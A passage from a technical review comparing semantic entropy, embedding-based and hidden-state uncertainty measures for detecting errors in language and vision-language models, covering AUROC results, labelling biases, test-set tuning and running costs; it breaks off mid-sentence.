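| Gemini, Semantic Volume | 0.667 | 0.606 | 0.542 | 0.592 | 0.602 |
| Gemini, discrete semantic entropy | 0.447 | 0.721 | 0.553 | 0.632 | 0.588 |
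| Gemini, self-consistency | 0.451 | 0.723 | 0.563 | 0.633 | 0.593 |
| MiniCPM, radial dispersion | 0.712 | 0.596 | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.576 |
| MiniCPM, Semantic Volume | 0.717 | 0.609 | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.588 |
| MiniCPM, self-consistency | 0.724 | 0.676 | 0.546 | 0.678 | 0.656 |

With Gemini, the embedding measures have a slightly higher average, but only because of the audio questions. On those, self-consistency and semantic entropy both fell below chance, so Gemini's answers were more likely to be right when they disagreed with one another. On the other three types, semantic entropy averages 0.635 and radial dispersion 0.583. The two measures differ by about 0.10 on images and video. They differ by 0.04 on the mixed open-ended questions, which could be due to chance because the test set had only 200 such questions.

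With MiniCPM, the embedding measures do not lead on any type of question. Self-consistency is slightly ahead on audio and far ahead on the mixed open-ended questions, where both embedding measures perform close to chance.

Ghinassi and colleagues attribute the audio failure to how Gemini's answers vary on these questions. Their figures also suggest a problem with the grouping. For 601 of Gemini's 1,000 audio questions, at least two groups tied for the largest. If at most one of the tied groups is right and ties are broken at random, accuracy over all 1,000 questions cannot exceed about 70%. Yet Gemini's accuracy seems to have been about 83%. This estimate comes from a confidence score that was almost unrelated to correctness (AUROC 0.507) and had an AUARC of 0.835, since the AUARC of a random score is roughly the accuracy.

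Either the grouping model often separated equivalent answers, or the marking accepted several different answers as right. In the first case, the audio result would show that embedding measures are useful when the grouping fails, but not that they compare meanings better than a grouping method that works.

### Questions with the same level of agreement

Ghinassi and colleagues also checked whether embeddings add anything once the level of agreement is known. They compared only questions whose largest group of agreeing answers was the same size. Self-consistency cannot rank such questions, so its AUROC is 0.5 by construction.

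With Gemini, radial dispersion and Semantic Volume both scored about 0.75 on audio questions but were indistinguishable from chance on the other three types. With MiniCPM, they scored 0.64 on audio, 0.57 to 0.59 on images and video, and no better than chance on mixed questions. Differences between embeddings therefore sometimes help to separate right answers from wrong ones among equally consistent sets, but they gave no clear benefit in five of the eight combinations of model and question type.

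Combining the embedding measures with the reasoning-based method helped because the approaches failed on different questions. When Ghinassi and colleagues added both measures to their classifier, its average AUROC for Gemini rose from 0.601 to 0.643. Almost all of the gain came from audio, where AUROC rose from 0.463 to 0.639.

The same study shows how much the averaging method can affect a comparison. Semantic Volume leads self-consistency by 0.037 when a single AUROC is computed over all of Gemini's answers, but by only 0.009 when AUROC is computed for each question type and then averaged. A single AUROC also compares questions of different types, so a measure can get a higher AUROC by giving higher scores to the harder types, even if its scores don't separate right from wrong answers within any type.

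### Hidden states compared with entailment

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* includes EigenScore and DeBERTa-style entailment methods among its baselines. The main experiments used four vision-language models to answer questions about images and to classify images. The AUROCs below are averages over these models and six datasets.

| Measure | What it compares | AUROC |
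|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | Groups of equal meaning | 0.757 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | Graded similarity between answers | 0.765 |
| EigenScore | Hidden states | 0.716 |
| EigenScore with cosine similarity | Hidden states, ignoring their length | 0.746 |
| The paper's trained classifier | Sentence embeddings | 0.788 |

EigenScore improved by 0.030 when it used cosine similarities, which supports the concern that the length of the hidden states can change the original score for reasons unrelated to disagreement. The improved version still had a lower average than discrete semantic entropy, although it did better for one of the four models, idefics2 (0.746 compared with 0.725).

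The paper's own method, a classifier trained on answers labelled for correctness, does better than either. A version trained on data pooled from several models and datasets scored 0.766, almost the same as Kernel Language Entropy, which needs no such training. On trivia and arithmetic questions, when neither the models nor the datasets had appeared in the training data, the classifier scored 0.796 and Kernel Language Entropy scored 0.795. Most of the classifier's lead in the main experiments therefore seems to depend on labelled examples from the same setting.

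Both this paper and the omnimodal study tested UMPIRE, a variant of Semantic Volume that uses the answering model's hidden states. UMPIRE averaged 0.723 in the experiments with vision-language models, below discrete semantic entropy. In the omnimodal study, it averaged 0.657 with MiniCPM, compared with 0.588 for Semantic Volume on external embeddings and 0.656 for self-consistency. Gemini's hidden states are not public, so Ghinassi and colleagues ran Gemini's answers through MiniCPM and used MiniCPM's hidden states. UMPIRE then averaged 0.583.

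### Clinical images

In a broader comparison, *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight uncertainty measures on 12 vision-language models doing visual question answering (VQA). The 1,680 multiple-choice questions covered eight kinds of medical image, including CT scans, X-rays and microscope slides. The measures included radial dispersion and EigenEmbed, both from Nguyen and colleagues. For embeddings of length 1, EigenEmbed ranks questions in the same order as Semantic Embedding Uncertainty, so the study in effect tested Semantic Embedding Uncertainty too.

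Each model gave ten short responses per question at a temperature of 0.6. Fazla and colleagues embedded them with a biomedical encoder, which worked better on these questions than the encoder Nguyen and colleagues had used. For semantic entropy, they grouped the responses by the option chosen, which makes the grouping almost free of errors. Semantic entropy lacks this advantage on open-ended questions.

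Fazla and colleagues introduced one of the eight measures, which uses the probability the model assigns to the option it chose. The table gives the average AUROC for this measure and for the three that compare responses.

| Models | Semantic entropy | Radial dispersion | EigenEmbed | Option probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.587 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.603 |
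| Five open models, 27 to 72 billion parameters | 0.606 | 0.576 | 0.577 | 0.642 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.572 | 0.568 | 0.570 | 0.642 |

Semantic entropy beat radial dispersion for 11 of the 12 models. The exception was MedGemma-4B, for which both were close to chance. The two measures were within 0.01 for six models, and the largest gap was 0.046, for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. With the grouping problem removed, embeddings no longer had an advantage, and they may have picked up differences in wording unrelated to the chosen option.

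All the measures were weak on these questions, which the models answered correctly only 34% to 47% of the time. The measures best separated Qwen2.5-VL-72B's right and wrong answers on MRI questions, where the model was most accurate (69%). On endoscopy and histopathology images, where its accuracy was 32% to 34% and a clinician would most need a warning, no measure had an AUROC clearly above 0.60.

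Calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, was lower with radial dispersion than with semantic entropy for 11 of the 12 models. This result is weaker evidence than the AUROC, because neither measure is a probability and the researchers had to rescale both to between 0 and 1. In the omnimodal study, Ghinassi and colleagues found that fitting a simple curve to labelled examples removed most of the calibration error of the methods they tried it on.

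### Evaluations that do not test sentence embeddings

Some of the largest comparisons of uncertainty measures provide no evidence for or against sentence embeddings. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 measures on four tasks, using the code of LM-Polygraph, a software library whose developers published their own benchmark in 2025. To compare the meanings of sampled answers, this code uses either an entailment model or a cross-encoder, a network that reads two texts together and returns a similarity score. Neither gives each answer its own vector, as a sentence embedding would.

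A few of the 46 measures use the answering model's internal representations, but they calculate how far a response is from a set of reference examples, not how far sampled answers are from each other. Three of these measures were often among the worst, but their poor results are not evidence of how well EigenScore or Semantic Embedding Uncertainty work.

One task in the study required long factual texts, and another used responses of about 200 tokens that had to be faithful to a source. On the second task, response length predicted unsupported content from Llama-2-13B with an AUROC of 0.75, while the best of the 46 measures reached 0.69. The share of responses with unsupported content rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. A test of embeddings on such responses would therefore have to rule out that a measure works only because it reflects length.

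The ranking of the measures also changed greatly between tasks. Agnimo and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged only 0.09 to 0.13 for the same model on different tasks, but ranged from 0.30 to 0.71 for different models on the same task. A result on short trivia questions may therefore be a poor guide to which measure works best on long texts.

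*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, the November 2026 survey by Liang and colleagues, lists entailment models, language-model judges and embeddings as three ways to decide whether answers mean the same thing. It focuses on where uncertainty is visible in a model's computation rather than on which of the three methods works best.

Papers use the term "semantic entropy" for different methods. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), a study of languages with little training data, uses it for a method that has no entailment model and instead groups answers whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.75, a threshold chosen with the help of native speakers. The embeddings come from LaBSE, an encoder designed to work across languages.

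The evaluations that include embedding measures used mostly short or multiple-choice answers. In the omnimodal study, Gemini and MiniCPM wrote out their reasoning, but radial dispersion and Semantic Volume compared only the final answers. Neither that study nor the clinical one tested the most capable current models. The omnimodal study used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a lightweight model from March 2026, and the largest open model in the clinical study had 72 billion parameters.

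### Repeated errors

Neither semantic entropy nor the embedding measures can detect a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample. Paraphrases of the error would raise the spread of the embeddings slightly, but paraphrases of a right answer would too.

In the fine-tuning study by Li and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct repeated about 12% of its wrong answers on SQuAD word for word in all ten samples. This limits the AUROC of any measure that depends only on differences between the texts. Let $r_w$ be the share of wrong answers for which all samples are identical, and $r_r$ the same share for right answers. A repeated error has the lowest possible score, so it can at best tie with a right answer. Even if the measure ranks every other pair correctly,

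$$\text{AUROC}\le 1-r_w+\tfrac12\,r_w r_r.$$

With $r_w=0.12$, the AUROC limit is between 0.88 and 0.94, depending on how often the model repeats its right answers. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.705 in this setting, 0.295 below a perfect score. Identical repeats account for 0.06 to 0.12 of that gap. Errors repeated in different words would lower the limit further for semantic entropy.

Li and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model to vary its answers. One version trains it on several wordings of each correct answer, and another trains it to favor varied sets of answers over repetitive ones. The answers should then differ only in wording when the model has learned the correct answer, and also in content when it has not. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.705 to between 0.749 and 0.759, compared with 0.720 after ordinary fine-tuning.

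In other cases, most of the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, ordinary fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.732 to 0.803, and the best of the new versions raised it to 0.839. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on SQuAD, ordinary fine-tuning gave 0.749, while each of the two new versions on its own gave 0.710 or less. These experiments tested semantic entropy. Embedding measures might benefit less, because more varied wording would also increase the spread of correct answers.

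In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B sorted small photographs into ten categories and gave the same answer at least ten times for 4,058 of them. Among these 4,058 sets of answers, the paper's classifier assigned low confidence to 304 that were wrong, so the error rate was at least 7.5%. The classifier cannot detect errors when all the answers are identical, because every such set has the same eigenvalues. The sets it caught must therefore have contained some variation, such as a different wording or a few other answers.

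To induce confident errors, Fazla and colleagues replaced the correct option in each clinical question with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 percentage points, but average uncertainty rarely rose. The models mostly chose a wrong option with as much confidence as before. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 3 to 36 points for semantic entropy and by 5 to 29 points for radial dispersion, so neither kind of measure detected the change.

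Uncertainty on the original question partly predicted which correct answers would become wrong after Fazla and colleagues changed the options. When they added the "none" option but kept the correct one, semantic entropy predicted these errors for Qwen2.5-VL-72B with an AUROC of 0.773, compared with 0.717 for radial dispersion. For GPT-4.1-mini, both measures scored about 0.67. When they removed the correct option, both measures fell to between 0.53 and 0.59 on both models.

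The probability of the chosen option was a better predictor in all of these tests. A model can choose the same option ten times in a row whether it gives that option a probability of 0.9 or 0.999, so comparing the ten answers cannot distinguish the two cases. Hidden states may also contain information that the answers do not. In the mathematics example by Liang and colleagues, the small model's answers agree on a wrong result, but its hidden state is close to a direction associated with uncertainty. Both approaches need access to the model's probabilities or internal computations, whereas measures based on text alone were designed to work without it.

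## How labels and tuning affect the benchmark scores

An AUROC compares uncertainty scores with correctness labels, which come from an automatic rule in most of these studies. If a measure gives high uncertainty scores to right answers that the rule marks as wrong, its AUROC rises even though it hasn't detected any more errors. Tuning a measure on the questions used to test it can also raise its AUROC. Both problems matter for embedding measures because most of their reported gains over semantic entropy are 0.06 or less.

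### Random errors and shared errors

Label errors that are unrelated to the uncertainty scores do little harm to a comparison. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what such errors do to the AUROC. Let *a* be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and *b* the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Their expression simplifies to

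$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(a+b-1)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-0.5).$$

If *a* and *b* are both 0.95, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.77 and one of 0.75 becomes 0.725. The gap shrinks by a tenth, but the order stays the same, as it does whenever *a* + *b* is above 1.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar formula for labels that flip at random. It adds that when the number of questions is limited, even random errors can by chance favour one measure.

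The ranking of uncertainty measures can change when a property of the answer, such as its length, affects both the label and the uncertainty score. The table gives an invented example with reference answers from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The labelling rule rejects a correct answer because the answer is a full sentence and the reference is only two words.

| Reference | Model's answer | Truth | Label | Semantic Embedding Uncertainty | Discrete semantic entropy |
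|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carthage | "Carthage" | Right | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Elle Fanning | "Elle Fanning" | Right | Right | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Moon River | "The song Audrey Hepburn sang in the film was Moon River" | Right | Wrong | 0.25 | 0 |
| Great Train Robbery | "Hatton Garden burglary" | Wrong | Wrong | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The scores come from ten sampled answers per question. For the first question, all ten answers are "Carthage", and for the second, nine of the ten match. For the third, all ten answers are Moon River, but the sentences are worded differently and have an average cosine similarity of 0.75. For the last, eight answers give the same wrong crime and the other two each give a different one. Answers with different meanings have a similarity of 0.5, and the entailment model groups all the answers correctly.

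One wrong label lowers semantic entropy's AUROC from 1 to 0.63 and raises the embedding measure's from 0.67 to 1, which reverses their ranking.

Real entailment models tend to split longer answers into more groups, so labels that penalise length can also inflate semantic entropy's score. These labels distort the comparison to the extent that they inflate one measure's score more than the other's.

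### Labels from the same encoder

*SINdex* is the clearest case of shared errors, because it uses MiniLM with a similarity threshold of 0.95 both to group the sampled answers and to judge whether an answer is correct. The inputs differ slightly, since the grouping step puts the question in front of each answer and the labelling step apparently does not.

Encoder mistakes can then affect the uncertainty score and the correctness label in the same direction. Suppose the reference answer is "the Netherlands" and MiniLM places "Holland" too far from it. The rule marks "Holland" as wrong, and if the model uses both names in its samples, the grouping separates them and the uncertainty score rises. If MiniLM instead places "KRAS G12D" too close to the correct "KRAS G12C", the rule marks the wrong answer as right, and the grouping merges the two, which lowers the uncertainty score. In both cases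 the score matches the faulty label, so an entailment model that judged both pairs correctly would get a lower AUROC against these labels.

The size of the effect depends on how often the labels are wrong, which the paper does not measure. If 10% of the answers marked right and 10% of those marked wrong were mislabeled, 19% of the pairs used to compute AUROC would include at least one mislabeled answer. If SINdex ordered 80% of those pairs in line with the labels and semantic entropy ordered 50%, SINdex would gain 0.057 in AUROC over semantic entropy, which equals its entire average lead in the paper. These rates are guesses, but a label error rate of 10% is plausible with such a strict threshold.

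BioASQ has a further problem because its reference answers include both a 27-word sentence about a gene in fruit flies and a plain "Yes". A correct answer in different words is unlikely to reach a similarity of 0.95 with the long sentence, but a correct "Yes" matches its reference exactly. Sampled yes-or-no answers also form fewer groups than sentences can.

This could produce a high AUROC even if the uncertainty score can't detect errors. Suppose half the questions are yes-or-no questions, and the model gets 80% of those right. Suppose it answers the rest in sentences, which the rule always marks as wrong and which always have higher uncertainty scores than the yes-or-no answers. The AUROC is then 0.92, even if the score is no better than chance among the yes-or-no answers. On this dataset, SINdex scored between 0.91 and 0.94 and semantic entropy between 0.86 and 0.88, but both measures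 may partly be detecting the type of question.

In Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy, Karimi and colleagues also use one encoder, a MiniLM model, both to measure uncertainty and to mark answers as right or wrong. They do not report how similar an answer must be to the reference to count as right. The embeddings also determine which answer they mark, since the system returns the most typical answer from the largest group of similar answers.

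With three other encoders, the AUROC on TriviaQA answers from Llama-3-8B stayed between 0.855 and 0.860. The paper defines the labels using the encoder's own embeddings, so the labels may have changed with each encoder. The stable AUROC would be good evidence against shared errors only if the labels had stayed the same.

Shared errors probably do not explain most of this method's large gain over semantic entropy. Kernel Language Entropy also uses an entailment model, so labels that favour MiniLM should have put it at a similar disadvantage, but the gain over that measure was much smaller.

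### Labels from word overlap

Rules based on shared words are also sensitive to length. ROUGE-L is usually reported as an F1 score, which combines the share of the reference's words found in the answer with the share of the answer's words found in the reference. If an answer of *L* words contains the whole reference of *r* words, then

$$F1=\frac{2r}{r+L}.$$

With a one-word reference, a correct answer passes a threshold of 0.3 only if it has at most five words, and a threshold of 0.5 only if it has at most three. "Rome fought against Carthage in the Punic Wars" scores 0.22 against the reference "Carthage", so it fails at both. The eleven-word answer about Moon River scores 0.31, so it passes at 0.3 but fails at 0.5.

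Grewal and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 to test Semantic Embedding Uncertainty. This rule could have raised the measure's score, as in the invented example, if wordier answers also varied more across samples.

The uncertainty score and the correctness label are more closely related for Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy, because both depend on shared words. In its main experiments, the score compares sampled answers by ROUGE-L, and an answer is labeled correct if its word-overlap F1 with the reference is at least 0.5. "Swanee River" and "Moon River" have an F1 of 0.5, so either is labeled correct when the other is the reference. If the model alternates between the two, the uncertainty score also gives them a similarity of 0.5.

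Answer length may have contributed to this measure's gains, which were larger for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini than for Llama-2-7B, whose answers were shorter. This fits the developers' argument that entropy over groups works badly for longer answers, but the same pattern would appear if the rule marked many correct long answers as wrong. On summaries, word overlap still beat embeddings when BERTScore replaced ROUGE-L as the measure of quality, so its lead there was not due only to the use of ROUGE-L for both word overlap and quality.

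Of these embedding measures, only Semantic Volume has a reported human check of the labels. Li and colleagues had people check 1,000 randomly chosen examples, and their judgments agreed with the ROUGE-L labels (threshold 0.3) in 95.1% of cases.

Label errors are unlikely to explain the whole of Semantic Volume's lead over semantic entropy. If the 4.9% of errors are spread evenly over answers marked right and answers marked wrong, about 9.6% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer contain a wrong label. To create the lead of 0.058 on TriviaQA from these pairs alone, Semantic Volume would have to order, for example, 80% of them in line with the labels and semantic entropy only 20%. The lead of 0.039 on SQuAD would require a difference of about 41 percentage points. If the errors were random, they would have reduced the measured lead, and the true lead on TriviaQA would be 0.064.

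The check does not rule out a smaller bias. Li and colleagues report only one overall figure, which does not show whether the errors were mostly long, correct answers marked wrong or whether agreement was lower on one dataset. The check also supports this rule only for answers like those they examined. The same threshold could reject many more correct answers from models that write longer sentences.

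### How rankings change with the labels

Santilli and colleagues tested how much the labelling rule matters by changing only that rule. They compared eight uncertainty methods on answers that Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B gave to questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The models had to answer in one brief, complete sentence, which makes answer length a serious problem for rules based on word overlap.

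The study used seven labelling rules. Some measured word overlap, some compared embeddings, and others used a language model as a judge. The judges included Qwen2.5-72B, which received the answer and the reference, and AlignScore, a smaller network trained to check whether two texts agree.

Four human judgments on each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B were used to test which rules were most accurate. The two judges agreed best with people. The version of ROUGE-L that checks only whether the reference's words appear in the answer, in order, came next. It does not penalise extra words, so a model could list several answers and still pass. Sentence-BERT similarity and ROUGE-L F1 were very sensitive to the threshold, and the best threshold varied between datasets.

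Santilli and colleagues found that the ranking of the uncertainty methods changed with the labels. Answer length alone was competitive as an uncertainty score under word-overlap and embedding labels, but came last under the judges. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity (which averages the log-probabilities over the tokens), and classifiers trained on the model's internal states also changed greatly. The three labeling rules closest to human judgment gave more stable rankings.

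Rare words are another possible link besides length. Santilli and colleagues suggest that they could make a model's answer look uncertain and also reduce its word overlap with the reference. Rare words could also affect embedding measures if an encoder handles them badly.

Ielanskyi and colleagues asked how much a researcher could improve a method's ranking by choosing a favourable labelling rule. They counted how often each method ranked in the top three on question-answering tests, first with results averaged over several language-model judges and then with the rule that most favoured that method.

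| Method | Top three, averaged judges | Top three, most favourable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| Semantic entropy, not normalised | 13% | 33% |
| EigenScore | 13% | 25% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Probability of the least likely token | 13% | 50% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

Length-normalised semantic entropy did well with either kind of label. EigenScore, the only method in the table that compares answer vectors, doubled its share under the most favourable rule but still ranked below answer length. The simple methods based on token probabilities gained the most.

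Answer length still reached the top three in 31% of the tests with averaged judges, whereas it came last in the experiments by Santilli and colleagues. Models may write more when they don't know the answer, in which case length is a real signal of error, or the judges may have a length bias of their own. For a fair test, researchers should therefore report how well length alone predicts errors, but they should not assume that it does so only because of bad labels.

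Neither study tested a measure based on sentence embeddings, so their evidence about such measures is indirect. Embedding measures had no advantage on the multiple-choice clinical questions or on arithmetic problems, where answers are easy to mark and wording should matter less to the labels. This is consistent with inflated gains elsewhere but does not prove them, because the multiple-choice format also made it easy to group answers for semantic entropy, and encoders may be bad at telling numbers apart.

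Language-model judges can also share errors with semantic entropy. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model both to compute an uncertainty score and to mark the answers. AlignScore was trained partly on entailment data, so it could make some of the same mistakes as semantic entropy's entailment model. Two models from the same company may also make similar mistakes, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could have in the 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues.

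### Tuning on the test questions

An uncertainty measure with adjustable settings has an advantage if its developers can use the final AUROC to choose those settings. For each model and dataset, Raveendran and colleagues tried 450 combinations of settings for Embedding Semantic Entropy (nine compactness limits and 50 elbow limits) and kept the one with the highest AUROC in five-fold cross-validation.

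Five-fold cross-validation protects against overfitting if researchers choose the settings on four folds of the questions, test them on the fifth, and repeat this for each fold. Raveendran and colleagues instead averaged each candidate setting's AUROC over the folds and picked the highest average. Nothing in the method needs training, so a candidate gives a question the same score whichever fold the question is in. This makes their procedure almost the same as picking the best candidate on all the questions. Raveendran and colleagues report results with the chosen settings and describe no separate test set.

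The resulting bias could be as large as the method's average AUROC gain over semantic entropy, which was 0.005. If five settings are equally good and chance shifts the AUROC of each independently by about 0.005, the one that scores highest will look about 0.006 better than it is.

The chosen elbow limit also varied widely between models, from 0.01 to 0.42 on BioASQ and from 0.05 to 0.46 on arithmetic problems. The models may need different limits, but the values would also vary like this if the limit hardly affected the AUROC and chance decided which value scored highest.

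The paper describes no such tuning for the baselines. Standard semantic entropy has no distance threshold to adjust, but researchers could still choose between its weighted and discrete versions, though this would help much less than choosing among 450 settings. Picking the version with the higher published score for each of the 20 combinations would raise semantic entropy's average AUROC from 0.786 to 0.789 and reduce the lead of Embedding Semantic Entropy from 0.005 to 0.002.

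Tuning is less of a concern for *SINdex*. The paper compares thresholds, encoders, clustering algorithms and numbers of samples by their AUROC on the evaluation datasets, but it uses the same settings for all four models. It tested these settings on answers from Llama-2-13B. The average lead over semantic entropy is smaller for that model (0.049) than for the other three (0.060), the opposite of what we would expect if overfitting to its answers explained the gains.

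The labels may still have influenced the choice of similarity threshold for grouping. The best value was 0.95, which was also the threshold for marking an answer as right. A different value might have been best with human labels.

The AUROC that Karimi and colleagues report depends heavily on the distance threshold for grouping, and their paper does not describe a separate set of questions for choosing it. They did use separate calibration questions to choose the cutoff for accepting an answer, but that cutoff does not affect the AUROC. The weights of the five quantities that adjust the score matter much less than the distance threshold. Karimi and colleagues set these weights equal in advance, which gave an AUROC of 0.857, and four other weightings gave values between 0.853 and 0.861.

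### A fair comparison

A fair test would use the same sampled answers for every measure and grade the same low-temperature answer. The labels should come from people or from models that play no part in any of the measures, which rules out the embedding encoder, the entailment model and close relatives of the entailment model. If language models do the grading, people should check a sample of the labels, and researchers should report labeling errors separately for short and long answers and for answers graded right and wrong.

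Ielanskyi and colleagues found that when a single judge provides the labels, the AUROC varies with the choice of judge, with a standard deviation of up to 0.04. Using four judges roughly halved this, and there was little further benefit after about ten. They recommend computing the AUROC separately for each judge and then averaging the results, which gives a different number from averaging the labels first.

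Some benchmark questions should have answers that a program can check exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming tasks with automatic tests and writing tasks with formal constraints. Language-model judges had trouble with the writing tasks because a valid text can be completely different from the reference. Tasks that a program can check avoid labelling errors, but they cannot replace factual questions, since the best uncertainty measure on code may not be the best on trivia.

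The comparison should include both versions of semantic entropy, average word overlap and answer length. If an embedding measure's advantage disappears among answers of similar length, it probably came from length. Researchers should also report how much of a gain comes from breaking ties. If the labels penalise wordy answers, differences in wording could break ties in a way that matches the labels, even if they are unrelated to whether the answers are true.

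Researchers should tune every method on questions they don't use for scoring, and try a similar number of settings for each. The settings for an embedding measure include the encoder and the distance threshold. Those for semantic entropy include the entailment model and whether to weight the groups by probability. For both, researchers must also choose whether to add the question to each answer. When data are scarce, they can choose the settings on four fifths of the questions, score the remaining fifth, and repeat until every fifth has been scored. They should also test the chosen settings on a new dataset, because users often have no labelled questions for tuning.

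The test set must be large enough to detect the expected difference between measures. On 400 questions, where each AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.022, the difference between two AUROCs has a standard deviation of about 0.010 if their correlation is 0.9. At that correlation, a gain of 0.01 would be two standard deviations from zero with about 1,500 questions, and a gain of 0.005 with about 6,000. Researchers can estimate the actual uncertainty with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test questions and recomputes the difference between the two measures. Karimi and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to compare their method with Kernel Language Entropy. The bootstrap accounts for the choice of questions, but it cannot correct labels that favour one of the measures.

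## Running time and total cost

Speed is the other main argument for embeddings. To score a question, the language model first generates the sampled answers, and then a second model and some arithmetic compare them. Embeddings shorten only the comparison, so how much time they save overall depends on the comparison's share of the total.

### Counting the model calls

An encoder runs once per answer, so ten answers take ten runs. Greedy entailment clustering, as *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes it, tests each answer in both directions against one representative of each existing group. If all ten answers agree, each answer after the first needs two entailment judgements, for a total of 18. If all ten differ, it tests all 45 pairs, which takes 90 judgements.

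Between these extremes, the count depends on the groups. Number the *K* groups in the order in which they start, and let $m_k$ be the size of group *k*. The answer that starts group *k* has already failed to match *k* − 1 groups, and each later member goes through *k* comparisons. The total number of judgements is

$$2\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}k\,m_k-K\Big).$$

The order of the answers therefore affects the cost. With eight London answers and one each for two other cities, the procedure needs 20 judgements if a London answer comes first, but 48 if the other two answers come first. A program can skip the second direction when the first test fails, which cuts the worst case to 45 judgements if no answer entails another.

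| Sampled answers | Encoder runs | Judgements, all agree | Judgements, two equal groups | Judgements, all differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 26 | 90 |
| 200 | 200 | 398 | 596 | 39,800 |

Entailment clustering is quadratic in the number of answers only if the number of groups grows too, though papers often describe it as quadratic without this condition. With two equal groups, each answer needs about three judgements when there are 200 answers, hardly more than when there are ten. Nguyen and colleagues found that long answers tend to form more groups, which brings them closer to the worst case.

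### The 60-fold speedup

*SINdex* reports that its method was 60 times faster than entailment clustering at 200 answers per question. For this test, Abdaljalil and colleagues reimplemented Kuhn and colleagues' procedure with DeBERTa-large as the entailment model.

Few users would need 200 answers. In the *SINdex* experiments, the AUROC levelled off after about ten answers, and Gautam and colleagues found that using more than 10 to 15 usually added no more than 0.01 to 0.02.

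The call counts give a rough estimate of the speedup at ten answers, which depends on how many groups the 200 answers formed. If all the answers differ, entailment clustering needs 199 judgements per encoder run at 200 answers but only nine at ten, so a 60-fold speedup would shrink to about 3-fold. If the answers always form two equal groups, the ratio of judgements to encoder runs barely changes, and the speedup would still be about 50-fold. In both cases, the absolute saving is far smaller at ten answers because there is much less to compare.

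Part of the speedup also comes from using a smaller model. DeBERTa-large has 24 layers with a width of 1,024, while the small MiniLM encoder in *SINdex* has six layers with a width of 384. The arithmetic per token grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of the width, so DeBERTa-large needs about 28 times as much. It also processes two answers at a time instead of one.

A smaller entailment model would narrow this gap. Joo and Cho used one with only 184 million parameters for Cleanse. Researchers can easily change the model without changing the clustering rule. *OpenHalDet* (2026) did this when it replaced DeBERTa-large with RoBERTa-large, which is no smaller, because of a software incompatibility. A smaller model might make more mistakes, so researchers would have to check its groups as well as its speed.

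The encoder can also be large. Raveendran and colleagues use one based on RoBERTa-large, which has the same depth and width as DeBERTa-large, so Embedding Semantic Entropy saves time only by making fewer calls on shorter texts.

Batching would narrow the gap further. A graphics processor (GPU) can process many short texts at once, and Gautam and colleagues run their entailment model on batches of 512 pairs. All 90 judgements for ten answers fit into one batch, while 39,800 judgements would take 78 batches. Batching every pair in advance loses the greedy procedure's savings, but this matters little for ten answers. Gautam and colleagues also remove duplicate texts before comparing. If eight of ten answers are identical, only three distinct texts remain, and comparing them all takes six judgements.

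Embeddings save much more when a large language model judges entailment, as GPT-3.5 did in the study by Farquhar and colleagues. Comparing ten short answers can take up to 90 calls to such a model, which could cost more than generating the answers.

### The remaining arithmetic

Once the embeddings exist, the rest of the calculation takes almost no compute. The table gives approximate numbers of basic operations for embeddings with 384 entries. The determinant and eigenvalue rows exclude computing the similarities, which takes the same number of operations as in the first row.

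| Calculation | 10 answers | 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of every pair | 17,000 | 7.6 million |
| Determinant | 330 | 2.7 million |
| Eigenvalues and eigenvectors | 10,000 | 80 million |
| K-medoids, one round of swaps for every allowed number of groups | 740 | 2 million |

For comparison, MiniLM needs about 200 million multiplications to encode a single text of 20 tokens, or two billion for ten texts.

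The average cosine can be computed without comparing pairs. It depends only on the length of the centroid, as shown earlier for radial dispersion, so it is enough to scale the embeddings to length 1, add them up and measure the length of the sum. The running time then grows in proportion to the number of answers.

The time needed to compute determinants and eigenvalues grows with the cube of the number of answers, so this would eventually become the slowest step, but not at the usual sample sizes. K-medoids repeats its swaps until the groups stop changing, which Raveendran and colleagues acknowledge adds some overhead. With ten answers, even a hundred rounds would take negligible time compared with running the encoder.

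### The share of time spent generating answers

Suppose a language model takes 9.5 seconds to generate ten answers and an entailment model takes 0.5 seconds to compare them. A method that compares the answers 60 times as fast cuts the second step to 0.008 seconds, but the total falls only from 10 seconds to 9.51. If comparison takes up a share *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the overall saving is

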